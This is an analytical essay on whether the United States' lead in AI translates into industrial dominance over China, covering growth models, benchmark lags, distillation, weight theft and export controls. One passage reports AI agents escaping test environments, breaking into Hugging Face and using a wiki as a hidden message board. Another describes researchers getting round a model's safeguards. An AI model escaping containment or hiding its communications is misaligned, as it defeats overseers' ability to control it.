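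Estimated growth rates vary widely even among rich countries, which makes any comparison uncertain. In a simpler version of the model, the growth rate with free labour is 0.39 in Germany, 0.54 in the United States and 0.68 in France. Binder excludes even higher results for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data. Differences in how countries value their capital could easily be as large as any real difference between American and Chinese industry.

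China's idle factories and power stations count as capital but produce little, so they would lower its measured growth rate at current utilisation. However, China could use them to raise output quickly once robots could staff them. American and Chinese production methods would probably become more alike over time, since American companies could also choose labour-intensive methods for their new factories.

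The share of output that each country reinvests could matter more than its production methods. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if they reinvested all their output. One does, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. China already invests a much larger share of its output than the United States does, and its government has more control over where the money goes. But if a robot could pay for itself within months, American investors would have a strong reason to put far more money into factories.

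## How long does a lead in AI software last?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. If the average gap holds, China can match the best American models in well under a year, while automated industry would probably take several years to double for the first time. A software lead would therefore bring few extra factories unless the lead grew or AI progress became much faster.

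### How testers measure the gap

No single test covers everything a model can do, so testers combine many. Epoch AI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), both use item response theory, a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

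Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then looks up when American models first reached the Chinese model's ability.

With this method, CAISI (2026) found in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of the tests were private, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained for those two. On three public maths tests, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, almost as well as GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high as V4's.

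Measurements from the summer gave shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as the six-month-old GPT-5.2. In cyberattack skills it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was smaller on 70 short tasks than on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, but long tasks are closer to the work of an AI employee.

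In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, or programming what users see on a website. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an independent analysis, found that K3's lag behind the US frontier depended on the index used. K3 was less than two months behind on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index, 58 percent of which is based on agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index, but that score was preliminary, and its 90 percent confidence interval corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months.

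| Tester | Chinese models | Lag in months | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available at each time | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Since 2023 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | May 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 | July 2026 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 | July 2026 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | July 2026 |

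Estimates from November were longer again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, and Dan Wang estimated six to nine months. The gap could have grown without China slowing down, because the lag increases by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. Testers usually measure it soon after a Chinese release, when it is shortest. If K3 had still been China's best model in late November, its lag would have grown to about nine months.

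Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often used as an imperfect stand-in for Chinese models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress is uneven, so the same gap in ability can correspond to different numbers of months.

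### What benchmark lags leave out

The lag in real use can be longer than the lag on benchmarks. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. But once most models score close to 100 percent on a test, it can no longer show much difference between them, while harder tasks still can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28.

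But the Chinese models are cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A factory that needs only a fairly good model might get more use out of a cheap Chinese one. An AI lab trying to automate its own research would probably pay for the best model.

A model can stay out of public comparisons for months. Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, weeks before the company announced it in April, but Anthropic released no public model of about the same ability until Fable 5 in June. If the February version was already as good, the American lead was larger than public models indicated for about 15 weeks. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so adding 15 weeks to the measured lag could overstate the real one.

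Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. One can also estimate how long China will need to match the best American model, as the July analysis did for Mythos Preview. Based on the trends of two Chinese companies, it projected a match about 8.7 months after the April announcement, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The trend for Chinese models as a whole implied 11 months. This forward-looking gap was longer than the backward-looking one because Mythos Preview was such a large improvement on earlier models.

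### Why doesn't the gap keep growing?

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, a Chinese lab that learned nothing from abroad would fall almost six months further behind each year. But China's lag has stayed within a range since 2023 and may have shrunk in 2026. Either Parrack's estimate is too high, or Chinese labs benefit a great deal from being second.

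Epoch's figures on training compute also suggest a large benefit. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-5, though Epoch calls that estimate speculative. The compute needed for a given level of performance usually halves every eight months, which would explain a factor of 1.6 over that time. Something else must explain the remaining factor of seven, such as better methods, copying or training aimed at the tests.

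One way for labs to catch up is to use methods that others have published. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights. It finds that this openness helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of compute, since each lab can build on the others' work. American labs benefit too. *America First*, an essay on Kimi K3, points out that they now use several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered. However, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) observes that Chinese labs seem to be keeping more of their best models private, so there may be less published work to learn from.

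Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including the results of failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. Moves within the United States may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, though similar access to chips could also explain it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists returning researchers among the ways China benefits from American work, along with espionage, smuggled chips and distillation. The effect of these moves to China is harder to assess, because there is little public evidence on how many months returning researchers save.

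Chinese labs can also rediscover a method independently. Knowing that something is possible helps, because a team can then give up on fewer good ideas and avoid some dead ends. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek used training compute efficiently enough to come close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the amount. A lab that can do this would probably find many of its rivals' methods eventually, even if nothing leaked, so rediscovery is harder to prevent than the other ways a lead erodes.

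### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It saves a trailing company the expense of working out good answers and provides examples of how a better model reasons or uses tools. The company can also use the better model to grade the answers of the model it is training. All of this requires access to the better model, which any company that sells its models has to give its customers.

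Anthropic reports that it has traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese labs, and argues that those labs stay close because of this and loopholes in the chip controls. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But others also think that distillation plays a part. *America First* concludes that K3 borrows something from American models, but stresses that this does not explain all of its abilities. Tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation the American contribution most worth attention, because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to reduce.

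How much distillation helps is uncertain. The July analysis found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could the fact that catching up is easier than leading. The index also tests widely known skills that labs can train for. The analysis looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which may just have been lucky.

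K3's strengths and weaknesses also fit distillation. K3 was among the best models at building web pages but far behind at developing cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. American companies block many dangerous requests, so their models' public answers contain little to copy about cyberattacks. The same pattern could also appear if Moonshot cared more about web pages.

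Distillation can bring a follower closer to the leader, but copying alone won't put it ahead. Distillation also works only on models the follower can use. If an American lab kept a much better model for its own research, Chinese labs could not distil it.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are stored in files. Anyone who steals those files has the whole model without paying to train it. Parrack therefore calls the American lead illusory if a rival could close most of it overnight. Parrack also warns, citing a 2024 RAND study, that leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need government help.

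No theft of a leading American model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. That is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might not notice.

A theft would wipe out the lead in models but not the lead in compute. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, and its researchers could not learn how to build the next one from the weights alone. If the American lab then did research 1.9 times as fast and nothing else leaked, it would be almost three months ahead again after six months, and nearly six months ahead after a year. A single theft would therefore matter most if it came just before an intelligence explosion, when the stolen model could do AI research.

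### What could make the lead last longer?

Tighter chip controls would slow Chinese labs' own research and make stolen or distilled knowledge less useful, because applying that knowledge takes compute. Anthropic thinks stricter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that is a target rather than a measurement. Even 12 months is longer than almost any lag in the recent data.

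Secrecy could also prolong a lead, but a lab that does not sell its best model loses customer feedback and revenue that could have paid for more chips. These losses would matter less if the model were more valuable for doing research than as a product.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that leads will last longer once AI does the research, because people will still leak, spy and copy at human speed. If AI made one country's progress 100 times as fast, its rivals might still need months to take apart a new product and make their own version, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people, or none, would know the newest methods, and a human spy could not join a team made up of AI models. Kokotajlo expects it to be easier to stop those models from leaking secrets than to stop an industry full of people.

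Kokotajlo's argument about speed is sound, but it works best when the leader is already well ahead. If a secret takes two months to reach a rival and come into use, a leader whose research goes 25 times as fast as today will by then have made about four years' worth of progress at today's pace. But the rival would also have AI to help it copy, and copying is usually easier than inventing. If its AI were only slightly worse than the leader's, it might copy almost as fast as the leader invented.

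The claim that leaks would become rarer is weaker, because it applies only to secrets that people carry in their heads. A thief who copies a model's weights does not need anyone who understands them. Automation would make such a theft more valuable, because the stolen model could do the research itself. Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to be better at defending its computers too, which would help, but someone with authorised access could still copy the files.

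AI models may also leak secrets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and used a German software wiki as a message board, as Parrack recounts. None is known to have passed research secrets to China, but a company that cannot keep its agents inside a test environment should not assume that they will never leak its secrets.

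So far the data do not show leads getting longer as AI takes on more of the research. AISI's figures for cyber skills show a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. This isn't a fair test of Kokotajlo's argument, though, because human researchers still know the methods and companies still sell most of their best models.

### Slowing down on purpose

A leader may also choose to give up some of its lead. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller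 experiments and its competitors are still training models.

Even if China did not slow down, 3 days would be less than 3 percent of a four-month lead. Anthropic could lose more ground to its American competitors, but that would not change the national lead much. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, so Chinese labs will have less to distil.

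A slowdown by all American labs would shrink the lead more. Suppose China is six months behind and has been advancing as fast as the United States. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while China kept its pace, China would catch up. But if half of China's progress came from American advances and slowed with them, China would close only half the gap. *America First* similarly argues that slowing American labs would probably slow the labs that follow them.

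In this second case, the usual measurement, in calendar months, would not show the change. China would still be six months behind, because American labs working at half speed would have needed six months to make the most recent progress, which would have taken three months at full speed. Tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore argue for asking how the gap would look if American labs slowed down, rather than how many months it is today.

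Parrack thinks the United States can safely slow down. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not set it back much. It would also give labs time to protect their weights. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge China's capabilities. These arguments support a delay of weeks better than a delay of a year, which could erase the American lead in models and leave only the lead in compute.

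### How long is the lead now?

For public models, the evidence supports an American lead of about four to nine months. The lead is near the low end in the days after a strong Chinese release, and near the high end on harder private tests or in the months before the next release. China probably needs longer to match a major American advance, around seven to 12 months, but this range relies mostly on one forecast about one model. A lead of more than a year would require tighter controls, much more secrecy or a large speedup from AI research that China could not copy. Theft of the right weights could cut even a long lead in models to almost nothing.

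## Would AI-made designs be built in the country with the most factories?

During a lead of four to nine months, American AI might design better robots, drones and power equipment than any rival could, but most of the world's factories are outside the United States. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that most manufacturing would therefore take place abroad, even if the United States had a big lead in AI that could do most human work. He calls the piece speculative and is least certain about how fast technology would spread between countries.

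### From American AI to German robots

Davidson argues that AI work is worth most when companies combine it with machines, raw materials and people who can do manual work. Most of these are outside the United States, so many of the best uses for American AI would be too. American AI companies compete fiercely and would sell to foreign factories. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in Germany how to use existing factories and machines there to build new technologies, such as better robots. Those robots would start out in Germany, and if they could build more robots, so would each later generation.

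Most of the world's industry is outside the United States. The country accounts for about 17 percent of global manufacturing value added, and according to the International Federation of Robotics (2025), it had only 8.4 percent of the world's factory robots in 2024.

The pattern is less certain to continue, because companies can ship robots. Binder thinks people could build an automated economy almost anywhere. Investors might then choose places with cheap energy and quick permits over places with old factories. But a small starting share takes a long time to overcome. Suppose the United States began with 17 percent of the world's industry and doubled its output every 12 months, while the rest of the world doubled its output every 15 months. The American share would take more than 11 years to reach half. Even if the rest of the world took 18 months to double, the United States would need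 almost seven years to reach half.

### Who designs, builds, owns and profits

One country can design a product that another builds, and investors in a third can own the factory. Nvidia, for example, designs AI chips in the United States and earns large profits, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. In the German example, an American company's AI designs what Germans build. Who profits depends mainly on how many companies sell AI of that quality.

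Davidson expects a single AI company to charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, while competition between several AI companies might leave most of the gains to the German companies. Suppose a factory earns $10 million a year without AI and would earn $30 million with the best AI, before paying for the AI, which costs the seller $1 million a year to run. A single seller could charge almost $20 million a year, because the factory's owner would still earn slightly more than without AI. Several sellers with equally good AI would undercut one another until the price was close to $1 million.

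In a third case, one company has the best AI, and a rival's weaker AI would raise the factory's earnings to only $25 million. If the rival charges its cost of $1 million, the factory's owner can keep $24 million by using the rival's AI. The leader can then charge just under $6 million.

| Who sells the AI | Price per year | Seller's profit | Factory owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | almost $20 million | almost $19 million | close to zero |
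| A leader and a weaker rival | almost $6 million | almost $5 million (leader) | just over $14 million |
| Several equally good companies | about $1 million | close to zero | about $19 million |

American companies' share of the gains therefore depends on how much better their AI is than the best alternative, which might be a Chinese model that anyone can download.

Competition pushes prices down to cost only if sellers have enough chips to serve everyone. Otherwise, factories have to outbid one another. Compute has been scarce in 2026. In March, Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at peak hours, and by May it had agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Even so, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price 20 percent below that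 of Fable 5.1, which could reflect competition, lower running costs or both.

Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies could also use their profits to buy foreign factories. This would take a long time, since Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Each year, $1 trillion of spending would buy 0.25 percent of that stock.

Ownership matters most for income. An American owner of a German plant would receive its profits, although its output would still count towards German GDP. In a war or a trade dispute, location would matter more, because the German government could stop the plant's exports or order it to make something else.

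### A drone, a machine tool and a chip

Davidson treats all manufacturing alike, but products vary greatly in how easily one country can build what AI has designed in another.

| Product | What a file of instructions can contain | What the builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Frame, circuit layout, parts list and flight software | Motors, batteries, magnets and ordinary chips |
| Machine tool | Dimensions, permitted errors, control software and assembly steps | Stable castings, precise bearings, accurate machines to make the parts, and practice in fitting them |
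| Advanced chip | The layout of the circuits | Lithography machines, very pure materials, and a production process that engineers have tuned over thousands of steps |

A small drone is the easiest of the three to build in another country. Much of its performance comes from software, which a builder can copy at almost no cost, and suppliers already sell most of the parts. Ukraine has shown that a country can build drones in large numbers without a huge industry, but the cheapest place to build them would probably be near Shenzhen's component makers. The design would also be hard to keep secret, because anyone who buys or captures a drone can take it apart. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop a rival country from getting products such as phones and robots.

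Machine tools, which cut and grind metal into parts for other machines, are harder to build. A design file can specify that a part must be accurate to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, but achieving this takes a workshop with a steady temperature, good measuring instruments and machines that are already very accurate. A one-metre steel bar grows by about 12 thousandths of a millimetre when it warms by one degree Celsius. Skilled fitters also learn to correct small errors that no drawing shows. New designs would therefore go first to companies that already make machine tools, many of them in Germany, Japan and China. Binder expects these tools to be in short supply early in an industrial explosion, so their makers would be in a strong position.

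AI could make some of this experience portable. A human fitter can work in only one place, but a company could train a model on data from one factory's cameras and sensors and then copy the model to a thousand others, though those factories would still need the machines. Chinese companies have more factories in which to collect such data, and American controls on chips do little to stop them from doing so, as Luong points out. The Chinese government also lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Chinese companies might therefore gain the most shop-floor experience in this form, and they could decide whether to share it.

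Advanced chip designs are the least portable. Engineers fit a chip's layout to one manufacturer's process, so another manufacturer would have to rework the layout before making the chip. Production also requires equipment that very few companies can build. Davidson notes that if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. TSMC's success in Arizona shows that a production process can move to another country, but TSMC already had the process, the suppliers and years of experience.

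A country's number of factories is therefore a poor guide to where companies would build a new design. China would be the obvious place to build drones and one of several for machine tools, but AI-made designs for the best chips would go to Taiwan, South Korea or Arizona.

### German factories are not Chinese factories

Davidson's example involves an ally, and much of the industry outside the United States is in allied countries. China has about a third of the manufacturing value added outside the United States and slightly less than half of the robots there. Japan, South Korea and Germany together have about a quarter of those robots. If American AI mainly improved allied factories, production would move abroad, but not to China.

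Chinese factories might not buy American AI even if both governments allowed it. Luong reports that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 and had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese companies would more likely get American designs indirectly, by taking products apart, distilling or stealing models, or waiting until Chinese AI could produce something similar.

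Chinese factories could also buy AI-designed products from America's allies. They installed about 159,000 robots from foreign suppliers in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was 27 percent more than in 2024, about four times as many robots as all American factories installed, and roughly 40 percent of the robots that non-Chinese makers sold worldwide. If a German or Japanese company used American AI to design a better robot, its biggest market might well be China.

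The United States could ask its allies not to sell such robots, as it has done with chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key equipment to China, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. The decision was controversial in Tokyo because some Japanese companies rely heavily on Chinese customers. Robot makers would have similar reasons to object. Allied governments also have some leverage, since American AI companies depend on chip suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

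### What it would cost to keep designs at home

Davidson thinks a government would need a large, coordinated effort to block the spread of technology, because every company would profit from the sales the government was trying to stop.

The bluntest method would be to ban foreigners from using the best American models. American AI companies would lose much of their revenue, and some of their customers would switch to Chinese AI. The ban would also keep American AI away from most of the world's machines, where it could be most useful. The United States would give up income to slow its rivals, which makes more sense if it wants dominance than if it wants wealth.

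Secrecy would be more selective. American companies could keep their AI's designs to themselves and build the products only at home. That would limit them to less than a fifth of the world's manufacturing, and customers abroad could still take the products apart. Secrecy would work better for weapons the government does not export, and for chips, since taking a chip apart reveals little about how to make it. But even an announcement can help a rival. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks this alone made similar models much easier to develop.

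A company could also sell its AI abroad but train it to refuse to help customers copy the machines it had designed. There is a small precedent in software. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests connected with distillation to a weaker model. Copying would be harder to distinguish from ordinary use in a factory, where a technician repairing a robot and an engineer copying one may ask the same questions about its gears and motors. A strict filter would stop both, and a factory owner who could not get a robot repaired would have a good reason to change suppliers.

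### The export control on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly banned foreigners from using two American models, though not to protect industrial designs. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed a licence to export either model, Axios reported in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first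 known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. An AI trained to refuse copying would likewise refuse some harmless requests from factories.

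The ban did little immediate economic damage abroad. AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 was still available and most companies did not need the best model. It expected the damage to grow if the ban continued and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened. A long ban would also have hurt Anthropic's research, since foreign employees are crucial to developing its models.

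The political damage came sooner. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and warned against having only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argued that the order undermined the government's own plan to export American AI. Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI, and the ban gave them another reason to continue. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that the restrictions had sped up the rise of cheaper Chinese alternatives, as we would expect from Davidson's argument. But 18 days is too short to separate the ban's effect from that of lower prices.

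Allied governments complained but kept cooperating. While the controls were in force, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). They may have felt they had little choice, since no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres.

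The case proves that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, so the government may do so again. The case is much weaker evidence about what a lasting ban would do to foreign factories. Such a ban would have to cover all the leading American models and last long enough that factories could not simply wait for it to end.

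### Chinese models in American companies

AI also moves from China to the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It examined the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

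Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

This is an extreme version of the case with several competing sellers. Chinese companies developed the models, but the American users kept almost all the gains. A German factory could do the same, so free Chinese models limit both what American AI companies can charge and how much damage an American ban can do. However, these examples come from customer service and software, so they do not show that a Chinese model could run a factory as well as the best American model could.

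The chairmen fear that dependence will follow. They compare Chinese AI models to DJI's cheap drones, which had become common among American police forces, farmers and builders by the time the government restricted new foreign drones in December 2025. A model can be harder to trace than a drone, because companies can rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months. But the chairmen have a reason to stress the danger, because they want the government to support American open-weight models. And a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or the Chinese government decides.

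Access to future Chinese models is less certain. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. If that happens, foreign factories would have to rely on older Chinese models, and American AI companies could charge them more.

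## Does the speed of AI progress settle which advantage wins?

The value of a head start depends on how fast industry grows during it. If American AI let the United States automate its factories first, American industry could grow for some months before Chinese industry did the same. That might be enough to overtake a much larger rival if industry doubled every three months, but probably not if it doubled once a year.

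### A break-even rule

Suppose the AI leader starts automated growth L years before its rival. The rival has R times as much industry, and each country doubles its industry every D years once it has started. If the leader begins with 1 unit, it has 2^(L/D) units by the time its rival starts to grow from R units. From then on both grow at the same rate, so their relative size stays fixed. The leader ends up larger only if 2^(L/D) is greater than R, which means

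L > D·log₂(R)

Here log₂(R) is the number of doublings it takes to grow R-fold.

A rival that is twice as large is one doubling ahead. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of three months, the leader doubles twice before its rival starts and ends up with twice as much industry as the rival. If doubling takes a year, the same lead lets the leader grow by only 41 percent, and it stays about 30 percent smaller than its rival. A two-year lead would be enough even at that pace because, as Binder points out, it means four times the production.

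The lead that the United States would need depends on how one measures China's industrial advantage:

| Doubling time | China 1.6 times as large (value added) | China twice as large (electricity) | China 3 times as large (gross output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 24 months | 38 months |

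The current American software lead is about four to nine months. At one doubling a year, only the top of that range would be enough, and only if value added is the right measure. At one doubling every three months, almost any lead in the range would be enough.

Tom Davidson of Forethought did a similar calculation for a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and then had nine months before competitors caught up. To overtake the $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world, its capital would have to double about once a month. Davidson at first thought this was unlikely, expecting a doubling time of about a year, but later found it more plausible because an intelligence explosion might come first and produce much better technology.

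### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, the lead starts when factories begin to grow without human workers, which may be long after a lab finishes the AI. By Epoch AI's estimates of building times, an American company that broke ground the day its AI was ready would need at least 24 months to open its factory. A Chinese company that got similar AI nine months later could still open its factory first, because construction would take 15 to 18 months. Converting old car plants would help the American company, but slow construction could still erase its software lead.

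The rule also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. In Binder's model, the first doubling could take more than four years. At that pace, a nine-month lead would add only about 13 percent to the leader's industry. The number of robots would grow much faster because it starts near zero. The leader could therefore have far more robots than its rival while the two countries' total output had hardly changed.

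If one country kept doubling faster than the other, it would eventually overcome any lead the other had. Quality matters too, because machines twice as productive as the rival's would cancel out a twofold disadvantage in size, and any head start would then put the leader ahead. Copying weakens both advantages by shortening the lead and spreading the better designs. Trade helps whichever country can buy more of the machines it lacks.

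War could make the rule irrelevant, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind might attack before the leader completed a single doubling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could give rivals a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action.

### When larger economies grow faster

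With a constant doubling time, neither country can pull further ahead once both are growing. Davidson considers a case in which growth itself keeps speeding up. Automated industry could spend its output on more robots and AI workers, and some of those workers could improve technology, which would make the next round of growth faster. Davidson uses this formula for a country that does not trade or share technology:

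Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is the country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the overall speed. The growth rate rises in proportion to output, so the larger economy always grows faster. If one country starts with 2 units of output and another with 1, the smaller has reached only 1.33 when the larger reaches 4, and 1.8 when the larger reaches 20. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

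This hardly changes the lead the AI leader needs. Against a rival twice as large, it still has to complete its first doubling before the rival starts. But the stakes are much higher, because once both countries are growing, the larger one keeps pulling away. If its lead were slightly too short, the AI leader would fall further behind every year.

#### Why half the world matters

Because countries can trade with one another, the comparison is between trading blocs rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade among themselves, and their combined economy would be about three times as large and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

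Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure follows if American output, now a quarter of the world's, grows eightfold relative to everyone else's. China could also pass half of world output if it led in AI, especially if developing superhuman AI required a huge industrial build-out.

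The United States and its allies already have more than half of world GDP, but they are weaker in manufacturing. The United States, the European Union and Japan together have only 39 percent of manufacturing value added, so a bloc would need many other members to reach half. It would also have to stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this might refuse to join the first group. A shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop parts of its economy from breaking away.

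Cutting off trade would reduce output at first, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson suggests that output might fall by a factor of three. To recover, it would have to double about 1.6 times, which takes 19 months at one doubling a year or seven weeks at one a month. Faster growth therefore shortens the shortages. A government might accept a few weeks of them for the sake of lasting dominance, but would find a year and a half much harder to accept.

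#### How copying weakens the argument

China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. If followers can do the same after AI automates most work, a larger economy will not necessarily keep growing faster than a smaller one. Davidson finds this objection fairly convincing. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

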